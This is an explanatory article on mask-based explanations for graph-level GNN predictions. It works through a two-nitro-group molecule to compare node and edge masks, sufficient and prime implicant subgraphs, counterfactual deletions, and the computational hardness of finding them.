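# Node and edge masks as explanations of whole-graph predictions

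## Whole-graph predictions and the masks that explain them

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. In a graph of a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. In a graph of a discussion thread, the nodes are users, and an edge joins two users if one replied to the other. A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. Some GNNs give an output for every node or every edge. In graph-level prediction, the GNN gives one output for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is mutagenic.

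A chemist who gets the answer "mutagenic" will want to know which atoms and bonds lay behind it. Most methods for explaining such outputs produce a mask, a list of zeros and ones with a 1 for each node or edge that belongs to the explanation. A method that does this for an already trained model is an explainer. The format is simple. The hard part is deciding which nodes and edges deserve a 1, and a graph of eight atoms is already big enough to make it hard:

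```
O1              O3
  \            /
   N1--C1--C2--N2
  /            \
O2              O4
```

In the two-nitro example, the graph has nodes O1, O2, N1, C1, C2, N2, O3 and O4, and edges O1–N1, O2–N1, N1–C1, C1–C2, C2–N2, N2–O3 and N2–O4. Each end has a nitro group, a nitrogen with two oxygens, which is a known cause of mutagenicity. Suppose the label is positive if at least one N has two O neighbours, and the model follows that rule exactly.

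### From atoms to one label

Each node begins with a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. For an atom the vector may simply record the element. The network then revises all the vectors, layer by layer. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, split the work of a layer into three steps. The model computes a message between neighbouring nodes from their current vectors. For every node it aggregates the incoming messages into one, for instance by adding them. Then it updates the node's vector by combining the old vector with the aggregated message. In symbols, with $h_u^{(l)}$ for the vector of node $u$ at layer $l$ and $N(u)$ for its neighbours:

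$$h_u^{(l+1)} = \mathrm{UPD}\Big(\mathrm{AGG}\big\{\mathrm{MSG}(h_u^{(l)}, h_v^{(l)}) : v \in N(u)\big\},\; h_u^{(l)}\Big)$$

After the last layer, a node-level model applies a classifier to each node's vector separately, while a graph-level model first pools the node vectors by taking their sum, mean or maximum, then feeds the result to a small ordinary neural network that outputs the label (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024, *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*). Sums, means and maxima are the usual choices because the nodes of a graph have no natural order, and these operations give the same result in any order. Renumbering a molecule's atoms does not change its solubility, to use an example from Bahi (2026), *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, so it should not change the prediction either.

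For the two-nitro example, one can build such a network by hand with a single layer. Each oxygen sends the message 1, and every other atom sends 0. The messages sum to 2 at N1 and N2 and to 0 at every other atom. The update subtracts 1 from each nitrogen's sum, replacing any negative result with 0, and sets every other atom to 0. This leaves 1 at N1 and N2 and 0 elsewhere, so sum pooling gives 2. The classifier outputs "positive" because 2 is above its threshold of 0.5.

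A trained GNN would have many numbers per node, probably several layers, and less tidy internal values, but it would get from atoms to label in the same way. The hand-built version also shows why an explainer is needed, since the 2 that reaches the classifier doesn't indicate which atoms it came from.

### The definition, and the word it leaves open

In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) define the explanation of a whole-graph prediction as the nodes and edges that influence it. The explanation is a node mask $m_n \in \{0,1\}^{|V|}$, an edge mask $M_e \in \{0,1\}^{|V| \times |V|}$, or both, where $|V|$ is the number of nodes. An entry is 1 if the explainer identifies that node or edge as important and 0 otherwise.

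In the two-nitro example the node mask has eight entries, so there are 2⁸ = 256 node masks. The edge mask is an 8 × 8 table with 64 entries, but most pairs of atoms have no bond, so only 14 entries correspond to anything. There are 14 because software stores each of the seven undirected edges once per direction, since messages travel both ways along it. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, call the two directions arcs and note that an explainer may score each arc separately. Masking arcs separately would give 2¹⁴ = 16,384 edge masks. But half a bond is not a part of a molecule, so the natural convention is one value per undirected edge, which gives 2⁷ = 128 edge masks. Di Mauro and colleagues found that choosing arcs or whole edges can change the outcome of comparisons between edge rankings.

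Zhang and colleagues never define "influence". Their next sentence, about what the explainer identifies as important, doesn't clarify it, because it makes a part of the graph important whenever some explainer marks it. The definition therefore gives no way to tell a right mask from a wrong one. This matters little for their own purpose, because they want a common format for the output of eight explainers, which they then rank by a score of their own.

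Whether O1 influenced the prediction depends on what "influence" means. Deleting O1 from the graph leaves the label positive, since N2 still has its two oxygens, so by that test O1 had no influence. The same is true of each of the other seven atoms, which leads to the absurd conclusion that nothing in the graph influenced the label. But deleting O1 lowers the pooled number from 2 to 1, so by that measure O1 did have an influence, and so did O2, O3, O4 and both nitrogens. If only O1, O2 and N1 are kept, the label is still positive, but deleting O1 would then change it.

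These are different questions about one model and one graph, and each has a definite answer. Di Mauro and colleagues point out that an attribution (a score for how much each part contributed) means something only relative to a question about the model. The attribution also depends on which outcome is being explained. The *torch_geometric.explain* documentation for PyTorch Geometric, a software library for GNNs, describes two settings, one for explaining the model's prediction and one for explaining the phenomenon the model is meant to predict. If a model classifies a molecule as mutagenic because of an irrelevant carbon chain, the two settings require different masks. The two-nitro example assumes that the model and the true rule agree, so this difference does not arise.

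### Hard masks and soft masks

The masks so far are hard, meaning every entry is 0 or 1. Longa and colleagues contrast them with soft masks, whose entries can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A threshold turns a soft mask into a hard one. The complement of a hard mask is the mask with every entry flipped.

A hard mask picks out a subgraph, but a soft mask is harder to interpret. One can read its values as a ranking, with larger numbers on more important edges. Ying and colleagues read an edge's value as the expectation that the edge exists, as if the explanation were a random subgraph. Researchers accept this ambiguity because a small change in a soft value produces a small change in the model's output, so an explainer can improve the mask step by step. It cannot do this directly with zeros and ones.

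Any mask value other than 0 or 1 may add new meaning or noise to the input, which *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) calls the "introduced evidence" problem. For example, if the mask multiplies the messages in the hand-built network and all four N–O edges have the value 0.6, each nitrogen receives a total of 1.2 oxygens, which no molecule has. The update turns this into 0.2, pooling gives 0.4, and the label is negative, although every N–O edge has a value above one half.

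If the classifier's cutoff had been 0.3, the label would have been positive. The pooled value is always a whole number on ordinary graphs, so cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.5 give the same label for every molecule. They differ only under the soft mask, and that difference is unrelated to how the model treats real input.

Yuan and colleagues list a third type, the approximately discrete mask, whose values lie close to 0 or 1. PGExplainer trains a separate network to predict which edges matter, and *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) puts its masks in this class and says they ease the problem. They don't remove it, because a value of 0.97 is still not a bond, though the model will probably treat it as one.

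### What nodes can express and edges cannot

The definition allows node masks and edge masks, and researchers use both. Longa and colleagues tested twelve explainers and list six as giving node masks and six as giving edge masks. They class SubgraphX, which searches through connected subgraphs, as an edge method, but Di Mauro and colleagues describe it as choosing nodes and say its results must be converted before they can be compared with an edge mask.

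The difference matters because node and edge masks can describe different sets of subgraphs. *EiG-Search* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a node mask as a selection of nodes that keeps every edge of the original graph between them, and an edge mask as a selection of edges that keeps their endpoints.

A node mask cannot drop an edge while keeping both its ends. For example, a molecule might contain a ring of six atoms with a chord, an extra bond across the middle. If the model responds to the ring alone, no node mask can show this, because a mask that includes all six atoms also includes the chord. Lu and colleagues draw a smaller example, a triangle in which the true explanation is two of the three edges.

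An edge mask, conversely, cannot select an atom without also selecting a bond and the atom at its other end. If the label depends only on the presence of one nitrogen, the closest an edge mask can get is the nitrogen plus a neighbour. It also cannot select a node with no edges, such as a lone ion in a salt.

The mismatch between node and edge masks is large even in the two-nitro graph, which has no ring. Of its 128 edge masks, 73 select a subgraph that some node mask can also select, counting the empty one. The other 55 leave out an edge even though other kept edges use both of its atoms. For example, an edge mask can keep only O1–N1 and C1–C2, but any node mask that keeps those four atoms also keeps N1–C1. Edge masks cannot reproduce 183 of the 256 node masks, because each of these keeps at least one atom without keeping any of its neighbours.

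Lu and colleagues use two theorems to argue that edges are the better choice. The theorem on exhaustiveness, the share of possible substructures that a selection method can reach, captures the triangle problem and seems right for substructures that contain an edge. The theorem on intuitiveness is less convincing because it measures intuitiveness as the share of an explanation's separate pieces that contain at least one edge. Every piece of an edge-selected subgraph contains an edge by construction, so edge masks always get a perfect score. This doesn't show that a chemist would find a single highlighted atom unintuitive. Still, an argument from Yuan and colleagues also favors edges. In some datasets, the nodes carry no information of their own and the structure alone determines the label, so a list of nodes means little.

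Whether using both masks at once solves the problem depends on how they are combined. Lu and colleagues take the union, which contains the selected edges with their endpoints and the selected nodes with every edge between them. Selecting all three corners of the triangle therefore brings back the unwanted third edge. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.explanation* takes the intersection, so an edge remains only if the edge mask keeps it and the node mask keeps both its endpoints. Selecting three corners and two edges then gives the angle. With the intersection, the two masks can pick out any subgraph, and the two-nitro graph has 1,709 of them.

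The kind of mask also determines what remains of the graph when the explanation is removed. If the explanation is the left nitro group, a node mask keeps O1, O2 and N1, and its complement keeps the other five atoms. The bond N1–C1 joins the two parts and belongs to neither. An edge mask keeps the bonds O1–N1 and O2–N1, and its complement keeps every other bond, including N1–C1, so N1 is an endpoint in both parts. In the library code, an edge mask alone removes no atoms, so all eight reach the pooling step whichever bonds it keeps.

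Converting one kind of mask into the other also loses information. To compare all twelve explainers, Longa and colleagues turn edge masks into node masks by giving each node the average value of its edges. In the left nitro group, this gives each of the two oxygens a score of 1. N1, the central atom, gets 2/3 because only two of its three bonds are in the mask, so it ranks as the least important of the three atoms.

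### Why a whole-graph label is harder to explain than a node label

When the label belongs to a node, the explainer can leave out most of the graph from the start. A GNN with L layers moves information at most L steps, so a node's output depends only on what lies within L steps of it. Ying and colleagues build their method on this fact, and *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) and *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) also restrict the search to that neighbourhood. For the value that the one-layer network computes at N1, the neighbourhood is N1, its two oxygens and C1. It has three edges, so there are eight possible edge masks.

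Pooling removes this limit because the graph's label depends on every node's vector. All seven edges are now candidates, so the number of possible masks rises from eight to 128. Each additional edge doubles that number, so a molecule with 30 bonds has over a billion edge masks, which is too many to try.

A node-level explanation tends to be one connected piece, because a part with no path to the node in question cannot affect its output. Ying and colleagues point out that an explanation of a graph label need not be connected, because pooling collects contributions from parts that never exchanged a message. For chemistry, where a user may expect a single functional group, they suggest keeping only the largest connected piece. But if an explainer marks both nitro groups in the two-nitro example, the pieces are the same size, and this rule can't determine which one to keep.

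SubgraphX avoids the tie by considering only connected subgraphs. It therefore cannot return the two groups alone, because any connected subgraph that contains both nitrogens also contains the atoms C1 and C2, which are not part of the rule.

Such cases are not rare. *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) argues that when a label depends on several motifs (small recurring patterns) far apart in the graph, explainers that work within a fixed distance cannot recover them accurately. Its example is the classification task on MUTAG, a standard dataset of molecules with mutagenicity labels. In a benchmark that Longa and colleagues built around the same difficulty, a graph is positive only if it contains both a 3 × 3 grid and a five-node "house", so neither pattern alone accounts for the label.

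### Which mask?

The table lists some candidate masks for the two-nitro example. Edge mask entries are in the order O1–N1, O2–N1, N1–C1, C1–C2, C2–N2, N2–O3, N2–O4, and node mask entries are in the order O1, O2, N1, C1, C2, N2, O3, O4.

| Part of the graph | Edge mask | Node mask |
|---|---|---|
| Left nitro group | 1100000 | 11100000 |
| Right nitro group | 0000011 | 00000111 |
| Both nitro groups | 1100011 | 11100111 |
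| One N–O bond from each group | 1000010 | 10100110 |
| The whole graph | 1111111 | 11111111 |

There is a case for every row. Either nitro group satisfies the rule on its own. The two together are everything in the graph that meets the rule's condition. Cutting the two bonds in the fourth row makes the label negative, while cutting any single bond does not. The whole graph is the input the model received.

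Lu and colleagues face nearly the same choice with p-dinitrobenzene, a benzene ring with nitro groups on opposite sides. Their example task is to detect whether a molecule has at least one nitro group, so one would be enough. Yet they treat both groups as the true explanation. They contrast this with nitrobenzene, which has only one nitro group, to argue that explanations must vary in size from molecule to molecule.

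Explaining the prediction with a single group means choosing between left and right, and the graph gives no basis for that choice. Swapping the two ends leaves the graph unchanged, so a GNN computes identical vectors for N1 and N2, and any score that depends only on the graph and the model rates the two groups equally. An explainer that returns only one group must break the tie some other way, perhaps by using a random starting point or the order in which the data file lists the atoms. Di Mauro and colleagues, for instance, settle exact ties between arcs by taking the lower index first.

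Zhang and colleagues' definition rules out none of the five rows, so it doesn't determine which of the 128 edge masks or 256 node masks is the explanation.

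## Sufficient subgraphs: the part that keeps the prediction

One way to define "influence" precisely is to look for a part of the graph that is enough to produce the label. To test a part, we keep it, run the model again and check whether the label stays the same. The simplest version of the test deletes the rest of the graph. A stricter version requires the label to stay the same no matter how much of the rest is kept.

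Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, give a definition for each choice. Let $g$ be the classifier, $G$ the graph and $g(G)$ its predicted label. A subgraph $R$ of $G$ is a smallest sufficient subgraph if

$$g(R) = g(G), \quad\text{and}\quad g(R') \neq g(G)\ \text{ for every } R' \subseteq G \text{ with } |R'| < |R|.$$

It is a prime implicant explanation if

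$$g(R') = g(G)\ \text{ for every } R' \text{ with } R \subseteq R' \subseteq G,$$

and no proper part of $R$ has this property. The size $|R|$ can count nodes, edges, features or some combination. Under either definition, one graph can have several explanations.

The preprint of *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* calls the smallest sufficient subgraph a "trivial explanation", and the ICML version calls it a "minimal explanation". The newer name is a little unfortunate, because "minimal" usually describes a set that can't lose any element. *FAME* (2026), which computes explanations with formal guarantees for neural networks, reserves "minimum" for an explanation with the fewest elements. In those terms, a smallest sufficient subgraph is a minimum explanation and a prime implicant explanation is a minimal one.

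"Prime implicant" is a term from logic. Weinbauer, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Prime Implicant Explanations for Reaction Feasibility Prediction*, give the example of a rule that outputs "yes" if x and y are both true or z is false. Knowing that x and y are true is enough to settle the answer, and so is knowing that z is false. These two conditions are the rule's prime implicants, because neither would be enough if any part of it were removed. On a graph, nodes and edges take the place of x, y and z. Weinbauer and colleagues point out that only graphs inside G count as extensions of R. A prime implicant explanation therefore guarantees nothing about edges that G never had.

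### A triangle and two classifiers

Azzolin and colleagues compare two classifiers on a triangle with nodes a, b and c. The first outputs "yes" if the graph has an edge, and the second if every node has a neighbour. Both output "yes" for the triangle.

If only the edge a–b and its endpoints remain, both classifiers still predict "yes", and no smaller subgraph keeps that prediction. Each of the three edges is therefore a smallest sufficient subgraph for both classifiers, so their explanations are identical.

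For the first classifier, a single edge is a prime implicant explanation, because the graph will have an edge whatever else is added back. The second classifier's explanation needs two edges that together touch all three nodes, a set graph theorists call an edge cover. With only one edge, node c might be added back without its edges and have no neighbour.

Azzolin and colleagues use this pair to test whether explanations reveal anything about the classifier beyond the label. At a minimum, two different classifiers should get different explanations for some graph on which they agree. Smallest sufficient subgraphs fail this test because, on every graph where these two classifiers agree, both get the same explanations: any single edge if the answer is "yes" and any single node if it is "no". Pooling the explanations from a whole dataset doesn't help. Prime implicant explanations pass because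 they differ between the two classifiers on the triangle. Across all graphs, they also include every smallest sufficient subgraph, since each one, taken as a graph, is a prime implicant explanation of itself.

The example depends on what counts as a subgraph. It allows node c to be restored without its edges, which requires a node mask and an edge mask together. An edge mask that leaves all nodes in place, as in PyTorch Geometric's code, gives a different result. Keeping only the edge a–b then leaves c isolated, so the second classifier outputs "no" and its smallest sufficient subgraphs have two edges. The weaker definition is therefore enough to distinguish the classifiers. With a node mask alone, restoring c always restores its edges, and even the prime implicant explanations are the same for both classifiers. Distinguishing them then requires another graph, such as the chain a–b–c–d, where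 the pair a, b is a prime implicant explanation for the first classifier but not for the second, because d might be restored without c.

### When the definitions agree

For one large class of tasks the choice of definition matters much less. Azzolin and colleagues prove that if a classifier's rule has the form "there are nodes $x_1, \dots, x_k$ such that …", every smallest sufficient subgraph of a positive graph is also a prime implicant explanation. Logicians call such rules purely existential. They cover tasks in which the label depends on the presence of a motif. For a star with three points, with $E(x,y)$ meaning that an edge joins x and y, the rule is

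$$\exists x, y, z, w:\ E(x,y) \wedge E(x,z) \wedge E(x,w), \quad x, y, z, w \text{ all different}.$$

If R contains the star, bringing back other parts of the graph can't remove it, so the label holds for every extension. No proper part of R can be a prime implicant explanation, because no proper part gets the label even on its own. The rule "every node has a neighbour" doesn't work this way, because a node that is brought back may have no neighbour.

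The converse of the theorem is false, because a prime implicant explanation need not be a smallest sufficient subgraph. Suppose a rule labels a molecule positive if it contains a nitro group or a benzene ring, and the molecule is nitrobenzene, which has both. The ring and the nitro group are both prime implicant explanations, but only the nitro group is a smallest sufficient subgraph, because it has fewer atoms and bonds. A user who sees only the smallest one would not learn that the ring is also sufficient.

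The theorem can also fail when a rule mentions missing edges, as an existential rule may. For example, under the rule "there are two atoms with no bond between them", the chain a–b–c is positive because a and c are not bonded. An explainer that can drop bonds might keep a and b without their bond. This subgraph is also positive and as small as possible, but restoring the bond flips the label, so it is not a prime implicant explanation. The theorem holds for node masks, which keep every edge between the chosen nodes, and for motifs that list only edges that must be present.

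Agreement can also hold for rules that are not existential, such as "exactly one node is red", which Azzolin and colleagues mention. The smallest sufficient subgraph of a positive graph is its red node, and no larger subgraph of that graph contains a second red node.

### Two nitro groups, two answers

The rule in the two-nitro example, that at least one nitrogen has two oxygen neighbours, is existential and mentions no missing edges, so the theorem applies. Of the 128 edge masks, 56 keep the label, namely those that contain both N–O bonds of at least one nitro group. Either definition leaves only two of these, the left nitro group and the right nitro group. The two groups together and the whole graph are also sufficient, but each contains edges that can be removed without changing the label. One N–O bond from each group is not sufficient.

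The two groups are the same size, so neither definition distinguishes between them. Returning both is more accurate, because an explainer that returns only one omits the alternative. Azzolin and colleagues note that the full set of prime implicants is enough to reconstruct a logical formula. Here the set gives the formula "(O1–N1 and O2–N1) or (N2–O3 and N2–O4)", which describes exactly how the model labels the subgraphs made by cutting bonds.

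*MPGE* (Sarvmaili, 2026) adds a condition that can break this tie. The subgraph must keep the label and also at least 80% of the model's original confidence in it. Suppose the hand-built network turns its pooled number $s$ into a probability with the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-(s-0.5)})$, which equals one half at the threshold. The whole graph has $s = 2$ and a probability of 0.82. One nitro group has $s = 1$ and a probability of 0.62, which is only 76% of the original. One group is therefore no longer sufficient, and the smallest sufficient subgraph contains both. If the requirement were 75%, one group would be enough, so the size of the smallest sufficient subgraph depends on the percentage someone chooses.

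In Sarvmaili's experiments on five molecular datasets, the sufficient subgraphs kept an average of 8.6% to 15.5% of the edges, depending on the dataset. The method learns a score for every edge, sorts the edges by score, and keeps the top one, then the top two, and so on until the trained model's label and confidence hold. This finds the smallest sufficient mask along that ordering, but not necessarily the smallest overall.

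The masks delete edges and leave every atom in place. When Sarvmaili deleted all the edges, for 24 molecules per dataset and three trained models, the label and the confidence still held in 48.6% to 91.7% of cases. In those cases the smallest sufficient edge mask is empty, but the method doesn't allow an empty mask, so it returns an edge that probably means very little. When Sarvmaili instead kept only the atoms touching the selected edges, the masks were sufficient in just 37.5% to 61.1% of cases, so much of the information these predictions depended on was apparently in the list of atoms.

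Ties seem to be common too. Sarvmaili repeated the search from different random starts and measured the overlap between the resulting masks by dividing the number of shared edges by the number of edges in either mask. The average overlap was between 0.06 and 0.42, so two runs on the same molecule and model often produced masks with mostly different edges.

### Labels that depend on something missing

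If a molecule has no nitro group, deleting atoms or bonds can't create one, so every subgraph is negative, including the empty one. The empty mask is therefore the only prime implicant explanation and the only smallest sufficient subgraph.

In a sense this is correct, since the model needed nothing in the molecule to reach its answer. But the same empty mask explains every other negative molecule, and it would also explain the negative predictions of a model that looks for aldehydes instead. The two definitions work best for motif rules when the graph is positive, but neither gives a useful explanation for these rules when the graph is negative.

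Forbidding the empty mask makes things worse, because each atom alone then gets the negative label. An eight-atom molecule has eight equally good explanations, regardless of which elements the atoms are. Forbidding the empty mask is sometimes necessary, since some models have no output for an empty graph (a mean over no nodes is undefined).

*Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* treats the empty subgraph as the correct explanation of a negative label in its formal model of tasks like MUTAG, where either an NO₂ or an NH₂ group makes the label positive. Many explainers look for a subgraph that shares as little information as possible with G and as much as possible with the label. The paper proves, for positive graphs as well, that if the graph determines the label, such an explainer can reach the optimum with subgraphs that reveal nothing about the graph except its label. To prevent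 this, it proposes checking what the model itself predicts from the subgraph, much like the condition $g(R) = g(G)$. This check rules out arbitrary signals, but the empty mask on a negative molecule passes it.

A "no" prediction does not always give an empty mask. Azzolin and colleagues consider a graph with three nodes, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ share an edge and $u_3$ has none. A classifier that checks whether every node has a neighbour outputs "no", and a user would expect the explanation to be $u_3$. But $u_1$ is also a smallest sufficient subgraph, because it has no neighbour once the mask removes $u_2$. The prime implicant definition rules out $u_1$, because adding back $u_2$ and their edge changes the prediction to "yes". This leaves $u_3$ as the only explanation.

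However, an explanation that only selects existing parts of a graph cannot show that a motif is missing. *GRAPHSHAP* (2022), which scores motifs that the user lists in advance, found that neither GNNExplainer nor SubgraphX could assign importance to the absence of edges. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for a few edge deletions and additions that together change the label. The method runs SubgraphX to find the part of the graph that supports the current label and deletes some of its edges. A second network, trained to predict missing edges, then proposes additions typical of the other class.

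On BBBP, a dataset about which compounds cross the blood–brain barrier, Villia and colleagues found a label-changing edit for 81% of molecules, with three edge changes on average. CF², an explainer that can only delete edges, found one for 22%. Added edges don't explain the whole difference. A baseline that tries random additions and deletions reached 65%, with fewer than two changes on average. With a different trained model on the same dataset, Sarvmaili raised CF²'s rate from 2.8% to 63.9% by changing only how its scores are converted to a hard mask. Deletion can therefore change the label of more BBBP molecules than the 22% suggests. Under a pure motif rule, however, deleting edges can't turn a negative molecule positive, so the edit must add edges.

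If the two-nitro graph loses the bonds O2–N1 and N2–O4, each nitrogen has one oxygen, O2 and O4 are unbonded, and the label becomes negative. Adding any one of six edges would make it positive again: N1 to O2, O3 or O4, or N2 to O1, O2 or O4. Two of these, N1–O3 and N2–O1, bond one oxygen to both nitrogens, which satisfies the rule but doesn't form a nitro group. Each of the six is a valid answer to "what would have to be added?", so the tie has grown from two to six.

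One way to combine them is to treat each of the 28 pairs of atoms as a feature that is either bonded or not, and apply the prime implicant definition to those features. An explanation can then include absences, and the only explanation here is the six missing edges together. As long as all six stay absent, no other change to the bonds among these atoms can make the label positive. This explains the negative label, and a mask over pairs of atoms can express it, although a mask over existing bonds can't. But the list of missing edges gets longer with every extra nitrogen or oxygen, and Weinbauer and colleagues avoid this general version because it is "highly intractable". It also doesn't account for absent atoms, so a molecule without nitrogen still gets the empty mask.

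### How hard these subgraphs are to find

Checking whether a subgraph keeps the label on its own takes one run of the model. Showing that it is the smallest requires ruling out every smaller subgraph, and checking the prime implicant condition requires going through its extensions. The left nitro group has 32 extensions because five bonds lie outside it, but a two-bond mask in a molecule with 30 bonds has about 268 million.

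For ordinary neural networks, *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that finding the smallest sufficient set of inputs is NP-complete if the other inputs are set to fixed values, which resembles deleting the rest of the graph. A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly. If the label has to hold whatever values the other inputs take, the problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, which is a level harder, and even checking an answer is hard. Finding even roughly the smallest set is hard in the fixed-value case. With $n$ inputs, it is NP-hard to guarantee a set within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ of the smallest, for any $\epsilon > 0$.

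These theorems concern networks that take a list of numbers. In *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) give results for GNNs that label nodes. They look for a subgraph that produces the same label on its own, changes the label when removed, and still does both after up to $k$ edges are added or deleted elsewhere. Checking the first two properties takes polynomial time, but checking the third is NP-hard. An exception is APPNP, a type of GNN that spreads information in the manner of Google's PageRank. For APPNP, the third check takes polynomial time if the number of changes at each node is also limited.

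A prime implicant explanation doesn't have to be the smallest one, which makes the search easier. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that for decision trees, finding a smallest sufficient set is NP-hard, while finding one from which no element can be removed takes polynomial time. The usual method checks each element in turn and drops it if the rest still guarantee the label. This works because adding elements to an explanation can't break the guarantee. In the two-nitro graph, this takes seven steps. Going through the bonds from left to right drops the first five and keeps the last two, which gives the right-hand nitro group. Going from right to left gives the left-hand one.

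Checking the guarantee at each step is the slow part. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) speeds this up for ordinary networks by checking a smaller, simplified network first. Any set sufficient for the simplified network is also sufficient for the original, but it may include parts the original doesn't need, so the method gradually refines the network until the explanation is minimal for the original too. For GNNs, *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) describes a similar check. It leaves some edges undecided, picks one, and solves the two cases with and without it, using bounds to shorten the search. The check is meant to test resistance to attacks that change a limited number of edges, but the prime implicant condition also depends on whether any setting of the undecided edges could change the label.

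Returning more edges to a subgraph can often change a trained model's label, so running the model on the subgraph alone isn't a sufficient check. One run would be enough if the label always survived the return of more edges, as in the two-nitro example. *RACE* (2026) enumerated the edge subsets in 120 small synthetic cases, and in 60 of them, changing one more edge reversed a label change.

Even a perfect search can return too many explanations to read, including when the rule behind them is simple. One synthetic task in Azzolin and colleagues' experiments is to decide whether a graph has at least as many red nodes as blue ones. With 50 red and 30 blue nodes, any 30 of the red ones form a prime implicant explanation, because they preserve the label even if all the blue nodes are restored. There are about 47 trillion such sets.

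Weinbauer and colleagues computed every prime implicant explanation for a GNN trained to predict whether a chemical reaction is feasible. Each graph overlays the molecules before and after the reaction. To keep the search manageable, they used graphs of at most 25 nodes and considered only connected subgraphs that contain the bonds the reaction changes. The algorithm starts from the whole graph and removes edges step by step. When the GNN gives a subgraph the other label, the algorithm discards that subgraph and every subgraph inside it, because each of them can be extended to one with the wrong label. The explanations are the remaining subgraphs that contain no smaller remaining subgraph. The median reaction had 33 explanations, and one had 823.

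Weinbauer and colleagues compared the results with the explanations a chemist would expect for 179 reactions, using a scale from 1 (exact match) to 6 (the expected part is missing). Only 3% of the explanations got a 1 or 2, and 70% got a 5 or 6. Often the explanation contained the expected atoms plus many others. The strict definition is probably part of the reason. If the model mislabels even one odd fragment that contains the expected atoms, those atoms no longer count as an explanation on their own, and more must be added. When they lowered the probability threshold for "feasible" from 0.5 to 0.2, the share with a 1 or 2 rose to 16%. At 0.1, many explanations shrank to the changing bonds alone, and the share of 6s rose sharply.

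## Necessary subgraphs, and asking for both at once

The test for sufficiency keeps the explanation and deletes the rest of the graph. The test for necessity deletes only the explanation, and the explanation is necessary if the label changes. In the two-nitro example, one nitro group is sufficient but not necessary, because the other group keeps the label positive.

The matching search problem is to find the smallest deletion that flips the label. If $G \setminus D$ is what remains of the graph after deleting $D$, the conditions are

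$$g(G \setminus D) \neq g(G), \quad\text{and}\quad g(G \setminus D') = g(G)\ \text{ for every } D' \subseteq G \text{ with } |D'| < |D|.$$

Such a deletion is a counterfactual explanation, because it describes how the input would have to differ for the model to give another answer. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) defines the term more broadly, as the smallest change to a graph's structure or node features that alters the prediction. It also notes that early methods searched only inside the input graph. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) also allows added edges and altered features. A mask can only express deletions, but this doesn't matter in the two-nitro graph, since adding bonds can't break up a nitro group.

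Cutting any single bond in that graph leaves the label unchanged, but cutting two bonds flips it for four of the 21 possible pairs, each with one N–O bond from each group. With a node mask, nine pairs of atoms flip the label, because removing any of a group's three atoms breaks the group. The number of equally small deletions grows as groups are added. TNT has three nitro groups, so under the same rule it has eight smallest deletions, each with three bonds.

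A smallest deletion shows a chemist what to change, but it is easy to mistake for the cause. O1–N1 and N2–O3 are each half of a different group, and the two bonds alone would get a negative label. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* gives the example of a molecule that is mutagenic because of its nitrobenzene structure. A search for necessity alone returned three edges. Deleting them breaks the structure, but they are not enough to produce the label on their own. A search for sufficiency alone returned the whole structure plus edges from other carbon rings.

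### One mask, two conditions

CF², mentioned in the previous section, comes from the same work and looks for one mask that passes both tests. Let $A$ be the graph's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each bonded pair, and let $X$ be the table of node features. CF² learns an edge mask $M$ and a feature mask $F$. With $\hat y$ for the model's original label and $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the factual and counterfactual conditions are

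$$\arg\max_c P(c \mid A \odot M,\ X \odot F) = \hat y,$$

$$\arg\max_c P(c \mid A - A \odot M,\ X - X \odot F) \neq \hat y.$$

Among the masks that satisfy both conditions, CF² looks for the one with the fewest 1s. Without that requirement, the whole graph would usually qualify, since keeping everything preserves the label and deleting everything usually changes it. But Sarvmaili's trained models often gave a molecule the same label after all its bonds were removed, and for such a molecule even the full edge mask fails the counterfactual condition.

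If we ignore features, 40 of the 128 edge masks in the two-nitro example satisfy both conditions. The four smallest have three bonds each: one complete nitro group and one bond from the other. The complete group keeps the label, and the extra bond ensures that deleting the explanation breaks the second group too. None of these four was among the five candidates in the first section. They are correct by the definition, but a chemist would struggle to say why they include all of one group and only half of the other.

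To search step by step, CF² works with soft masks and minimises

$$\lVert M \rVert_1 + \lVert F \rVert_1 + \lambda\big(\alpha L_f + (1-\alpha) L_c\big),$$

where the first two terms add up the mask values and the losses are

$$L_f = \max\big(0,\ \gamma + P_{\text{keep}}(s) - P_{\text{keep}}(\hat y)\big),$$

$$L_c = \max\big(0,\ \gamma + P_{\text{delete}}(\hat y) - P_{\text{delete}}(s)\big).$$

Here $s$ is the most likely label other than $\hat y$, and the subscripts show whether the model's input is the explanation or the graph that remains after removing it. The weight $\lambda$ balances the explanation's size against the two conditions, and $\alpha$, which was 0.6 in the experiments, balances sufficiency against necessity.

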